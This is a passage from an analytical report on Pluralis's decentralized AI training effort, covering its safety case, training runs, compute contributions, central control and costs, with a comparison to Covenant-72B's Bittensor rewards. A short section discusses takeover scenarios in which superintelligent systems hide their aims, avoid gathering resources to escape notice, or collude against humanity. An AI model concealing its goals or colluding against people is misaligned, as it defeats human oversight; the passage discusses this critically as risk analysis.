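Open weights have a similar problem, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Pluralis's plan is safer in one respect, because no one could download the model and remove its safeguards. But nobody could shut it down either, as the owner of a closed model can. Long and colleagues acknowledge that hidden weights could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They propose that a varied group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use.

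Long still argues that the scheme lowers the overall risk because everyone can see how the model was trained, many people have to agree before anyone changes it, and developers who get better results by pooling their computers have less reason to race each other. The last point conflicts with his account of the market two months earlier, in which rival training runs compete for contributors on how useful the resulting model will be. Shared governance protects against one reckless owner, but it is much weaker when the danger comes from a profitable model, because the people voting on whether to stop it would be earning money from it.

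Union Square Ventures relies on Albert Wenger's view that many superintelligent systems are safer than one. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a 2025 post on his blog Continuations, Wenger compares such systems to nuclear powers. A system would expect the others to attack if it tried to take over, so it might keep a low profile and avoid gathering too many resources. In an earlier post, he argued that cooperative systems could also help people deal with hostile ones. Wenger admits that several systems might instead join forces against humanity.

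That admission seriously weakens the argument, because deterrence would protect the systems from each other but not necessarily protect people from any of them. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system behave as intended. If so, building more of them doesn't guarantee that any will be on our side, and each one adds another chance of something going wrong. If every system had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that the others couldn't prevent, the total risk from ten systems would be about 40%. Wenger's argument works only if the protection that systems provide against each other outweighs this added risk, and he doesn't estimate either.

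Even if Wenger is right, his argument supports having many models, which Pluralis may not provide. If the giant training run at the end of Long's plan succeeded, it could produce one system far ahead of the rest, the outcome Wenger fears most.

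## What has been built, and has the payment scheme been tried?

Pluralis has trained models split across many people's computers, but it hasn't yet tried paying those people. It has held three public training runs since announcing its funding, and contributors earned only points on a leaderboard.

The runs listed in Pluralis' *What is Agora?* differ greatly in size. AI researchers measure training data in tokens, which are pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, and are unrelated to crypto tokens.

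| Run | Date | Parameters (weights) | Tokens of text | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

The last column estimates training computation using the standard figure of six operations per parameter per token. Training Pluralis-8B used about 16 times as much computation as Node0-7.5B and five times as much as Pluralis-13B, which Pluralis describes as a systems test. The company's website lists 531.8 billion training tokens for Pluralis-8B, but its technical report lists 500 billion, which matches 60,000 training steps of about 8.4 million tokens each.

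### How well did the training work?

Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 participants trained the Node0 model for a little over three weeks. Its loss fell to 2.75, roughly following that of a model trained in one place. But the machines had to exchange updates at every step, and this often failed. Some machines could complete the exchange with only 10% of their peers.

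Pluralis then built a new system, which *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Agora divides the model into seven stages and keeps copies of each stage on several machines. Each passage of text goes through one machine per stage.

Machines would normally send 5,120 numbers per token from one stage to the next. Agora restricts the model so that about 51 numbers are enough to reconstruct all 5,120. On a connection of 200 megabits per second, sending a passage of 4,096 tokens takes about a thirtieth of a second instead of more than three seconds.

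Machines with copies of the same stage also have to keep their weights similar. Agora averages 5% of the weights in the background every 20 steps, so covering them all takes 400 steps.

The Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It used 330 contributor machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000 a large group of them left at once, but the loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. In March 2025 Long called low-bandwidth model parallelism an unsolved research challenge, and this run is strong evidence that it can work for a model of this size.

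Agora processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which is 63% of the speed of a centralised setup of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips with the same theoretical computing capacity. Agora would therefore need about 1.6 times as much capacity to train at the same speed.

Pluralis-8B finished with a loss of 2.41. To measure how much the unreliable machines had hurt it, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same compression and averaging. The reference model's loss was only slightly lower, so the unreliable machines did little harm. But the reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, and because both models used the compression, comparing them doesn't show whether the compression itself did any harm. Snewin cites earlier Pluralis research in which the compressed design performed about as well as a standard one of similar size.

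Avraham and colleagues report no benchmark scores. The run also covered only pretraining, the stage before a developer trains a model to follow instructions, so it is weak evidence on whether anyone would pay to use the resulting model.

They argue that larger models will be easier to train this way. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines send between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so machines have more time to send data while they compute. However, new machines take longer to download larger stages, and adding stages lengthens the route that data must travel. The last stage held up the rest of the network, but Pluralis chose not to add machines there because the extra copies of that stage would have drifted further apart.

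In the Pluralis-13B run, machines passed data directly to each other instead of through central programs called trainers. This should shorten the data's route. Pluralis's summary of the run gives no loss or efficiency figures. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* counts Pluralis among the companies that have trained models over the internet at scale, but concludes that such training has lagged in practice.

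### Who supplied the computing power?

Pluralis supplied more than half of the computing capacity for Pluralis-8B. The company admitted no contributors for the first 5,000 steps. After that, it used eight of its own machines for the first stage, 16 for the last and four for each of the five middle stages. Contributors could join only the middle stages, where up to about 60 of their machines could take part at a time.

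Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, Pluralis provided an estimated 56% of the theoretical computing capacity and contributors provided 44%. Avraham and colleagues don't state this split, but they report a total capacity of 39,749 trillion operations a second, and about 504 trillion for each Pluralis machine in the first and last stages. The estimate assumes that the company's machines in the middle stages had the same capacity, for 44 Pluralis machines in all.

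Contributors probably did a smaller share of the actual work, because machines in the middle stages spent more time waiting. Weighting each stage's capacity by how busy it was gives contributors about 35% of the calculations in that period. Over the whole run their share comes to about 32%, since Pluralis did the first 5,000 steps alone. Even this may be too high, because it assumes that contributors' machines were as busy as Pluralis's machines in the same stage, and Pluralis's machines had more reliable connections.

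On 19 May 2026, before most contributors had joined, Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the capacity and contributors supplying 8%. Contributors' machines joined 107 times the next day.

Many contributors probably rented their machines. Consumer graphics cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, were in 55% of contributor machines, but by late June the most common model was the L40S, a data-centre card. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal home computer has. Pluralis' *Agora Client*, a guide for contributors, explains step by step how to rent a machine from the marketplace Vast.ai.

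Pluralis argues in *Agora*, an overview from May 2026, that using an idle graphics card costs only the electricity. A contributor who rents a card pays the market price for it, so that saving disappears.

Pluralis' *Requirements* also limited participation to North America in practice, because machines farther away, including any near the company's Melbourne hub, responded too slowly.

More people wanted to join than Pluralis could accept. Machines at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 got in, usually after hours of waiting. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators. With about 60 machines running for 34 days, that averages roughly 280 hours of one card's time per operator.

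Pluralis could therefore fill a run of this size without paying anyone. But all 612 applicants, with one average contributor machine each, would have supplied only about 1% of the theoretical computing capacity of the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. This supports Long's view that volunteers can't supply enough computing power for the largest models. Some contributors may also have hoped for a later reward, so the number of applicants may overstate how many people would contribute for free.

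### Who controlled the model?

A company-run service called the Authorizer decided which machines could join. It checked that they were running unmodified software, assigned them to a stage and gave them a temporary pass. Pluralis could remove a machine by refusing to renew its pass.

Contributors sent their weights to Pluralis's machines, which averaged them and sent back the results. The machines also saved copies of the stages, called checkpoints, to cloud storage every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized", but they want later versions to work without central control.

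They also write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but this was true only of contributors, who couldn't join the first or last stage. Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and saved their weights, so it could have put the full model together at any time. Snewin had already written that Pluralis wanted to move checkpoints from its earlier system into standard software for testing and further training, which would involve assembling a full model.

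The run almost certainly didn't use the method for making the weights unextractable. Avraham and colleagues describe it as an extension of the system and don't list it among the run's settings. The published method also doesn't work with Adam, and the run used AdamW, a variant of Adam.

Pluralis has published Agora's code, but Avraham and colleagues don't link to any weights. For now, Pluralis-8B is like a closed model in that one company can run it and the public can't. If Pluralis started charging for it, contributors would get a share only if the company chose to give them one, which is the kind of dependence Long had wanted to avoid.

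### What did contributors receive?

Contributors earned one point for each million billion operations their machines performed and another for each hour online. Pluralis' *Points & Leaderboard* stated that there was "no financial reward tied to your score at this stage". Early contributors got no bonus for taking more risk, although Long's plan would have given them one.

The run didn't test Long's system of spot checks and deposits either. Pluralis checked that contributors were running the right software, but in May 2026 it listed defences against hostile participants as "not yet implemented". People have much less reason to fake their work for a leaderboard place than for money, so a successful run without payments doesn't show that the checks would be good enough if contributors were paid.

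As of November 2026, contributors were still earning points, according to Pluralis' *Running Agora*, and the full list of software settings in Pluralis' *Advanced* included none for a crypto wallet or payment address. There is no sign that Pluralis had issued a crypto token or begun selling access to its models by early December. Contributors therefore had no credentials to sell or revenue to share.

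Pluralis still says on its website that models should be "owned by the collective". It doesn't explain who belongs to the collective, how large each member's share is or what rights a share gives. Pluralis could later use the leaderboard to divide up ownership, but it doesn't promise this in its rules for contributors.

### How much did Pluralis-8B cost?

The computing power for Pluralis-8B would have cost only a small part of the $7.6 million that Weiss reported. An H100 has a theoretical maximum of about 989 trillion operations a second, and a well-run data centre might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the estimated 2.6 × 10²² operations would take about 18,000 H100-hours, or about 29,000 at Agora's lower efficiency. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² operations, which would take about 34,000 hours at Agora's efficiency.

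At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for each H100, the run would cost between $87,000 and $102,000, or a little over 1% of the funding. The price would have to exceed $200 an hour for the run to use up all the money. These estimates leave out staff, test runs, storage and the 745 trainers that moved data between stages. They also include the computing power that contributors supplied for free.

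So Pluralis didn't need contributors' money to train a model of this size, but it would for a much larger one. Meta's 16,384 H100s could have done the calculations for Pluralis-8B in little more than an hour, but Meta used them to train Llama 3 405B for at least 54 days. That is about 21 million H100-hours, which would cost $64 million at $3 an hour, more than eight times what Pluralis raised. Llama 3 405B dates from 2024, and the largest training runs today almost certainly cost more.

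### Covenant-72B and its token rewards

Another project, Covenant-72B, has already paid contributors in crypto. Its developer, Covenant AI, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, using roughly 18 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B. Training began in September 2025, and Covenant AI announced the finished model in March 2026.

Contributors to Covenant-72B exchanged compressed updates only occasionally. Because the project used data parallelism, each contributor needed expensive machines that could hold the whole model. Jack Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants each used eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. He compares the result to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

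A program called Gauntlet scored the participants' work, and they earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues new crypto tokens to AI projects. Covenant AI also published the weights, starting with an early version that Templar Research announced in *Checkpoint One* during the run. Covenant-72B is good evidence that token rewards can attract substantial computing power, and that a project offering them doesn't have to keep its weights private.

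But it didn't test whether users' payments could repay the people who trained the model, because Bittensor's rewards came from newly issued tokens, whose value depended on what traders would pay for them.

The arrangement broke down within weeks. On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network, cutting off Covenant's token rewards and selling tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 in two hours.

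Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the rewards and hadn't forced Covenant out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, which strongly favours Steeves, accuses Covenant of having "dumped $10 million on the community". It also reports that Steeves relaunched the project four days later as Teutonic, with a new mechanism in place of Covenant's. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* describes fears among some people in the market that start-ups will use the network's token rewards to build their products and then leave.

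Whichever side is right, contributors still depended on a few people even though rewards were recorded on a blockchain. Pluralis's contributors would also depend on a few people if it issued a token while still running the Authorizer, because it could stop anyone from earning further rewards by refusing to renew their machine's pass.
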